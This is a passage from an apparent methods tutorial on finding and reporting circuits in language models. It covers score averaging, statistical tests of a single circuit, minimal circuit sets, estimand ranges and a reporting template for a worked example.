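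Researchers can also average connection scores before they choose a circuit. Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from different methods and got consistently better circuits. Averaging can help because the scores are unstable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some connections had positive scores in one sample of prompts and negative scores in another. Averaging improves the estimate of one circuit but does not reveal the alternatives. If C appears in half the runs and D in the other half, the average does not show that the network needs only one of them.

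Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much the circuits vary, for example by resampling the set of prompts 100 times and giving the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the spread of their error rates.

### Tests of a single circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for a circuit that someone has already proposed. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

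- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the performance of the remaining model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection added at random.

They also wrote two more lenient tests. One checks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits, and the other checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one.

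Shi and colleagues applied the three ideal tests to six published circuits. The two that programmers had built into a model by hand behaved as expected. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of these, the circuit for repeating earlier text passed two tests, and the circuit for completing software documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections made little difference in two of the circuits.

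A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the data do not contradict the ideal, so a poor circuit could pass if the test uses too few prompts.

None of the tests involves searching for other circuits. In the example, removing ABC leaves DEF, which does not work, so ABC could pass all three tests even though five other admissible circuits exist. Passing the independence test makes it less likely that a completely separate circuit exists, but doesn't rule out circuits that share a component with the one tested. These tests are most useful for deciding which circuits belong in the set.

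### Sets too large to read

A list of thousands of circuits is not much use. If the criterion is monotone and there is no size limit, every circuit that contains an admissible one is also admissible, so it makes sense to keep only the circuits that contain no smaller admissible circuit.

Removing components one at a time is not enough to check this. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components, one that copies the input x₂ and two that both copy x₁. The output is 1 when an odd number of the components are 1, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is x₂. Removing only one copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, but removing both does not.

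A short rule can often describe the remaining circuits. The six in the example are A and B with C, D or F; A and E with C or D; and B, D and F. If no short rule exists, a report can describe a few circuits that differ as much as possible and provide the full list as a file.

To estimate the range of the estimand, it is better to search for its smallest and largest values than to use whichever circuits turned up. Model class reliance is based on this idea. In the example, we would search for the admissible circuits that rely least and most on A. The result is still an inner range unless we can prove that the search found the true extremes.

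### When one circuit is enough

One circuit is enough to show that a small part of the network can produce the behaviour, or to build a smaller model for the same prompts. It may also be enough if the answer to the researcher's question is the same for all the known circuits. The researcher can then describe one in detail and mention that others exist.

Removing A alone would not turn the behaviour off, because BDF would still work. Turning it off requires removing a blocking set, such as A and B together. Even if the search missed some circuits, researchers can test this by removing both components from the full network and checking whether the behaviour stops. The result would apply only to the prompts tested, so those prompts should include any wording an attacker might use.

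### A reporting template

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts | Naming the person who receives the keys; one sentence pattern |
| Estimand | Loss of faithfulness when we also patch A |
| Intervention | Patch with values from a contrasting sentence; later components may react |
| Admissibility | Faithfulness of at least 0.80; at most three components |
| Search | One ordinary search, then one with a penalty for using A |
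| Merging | C and D are interchangeable alongside A, but not alongside B and F |
| Circuits found | ABC, ABD, ABF, ACE, ADE, BDF |
| Shared by all | No single component; every circuit contains A or B |
| Range of the estimand | 0 to 0.80 |
| Sampling error | 0.02 per score; BDF is too close to the threshold to be sure |
| Stricter thresholds | A is in every circuit found at 0.85 and above |
| Assumption | Adding components never breaks a working circuit |
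| Completeness | Complete up to three components if the assumption holds, apart from sampling error; otherwise an inner set |
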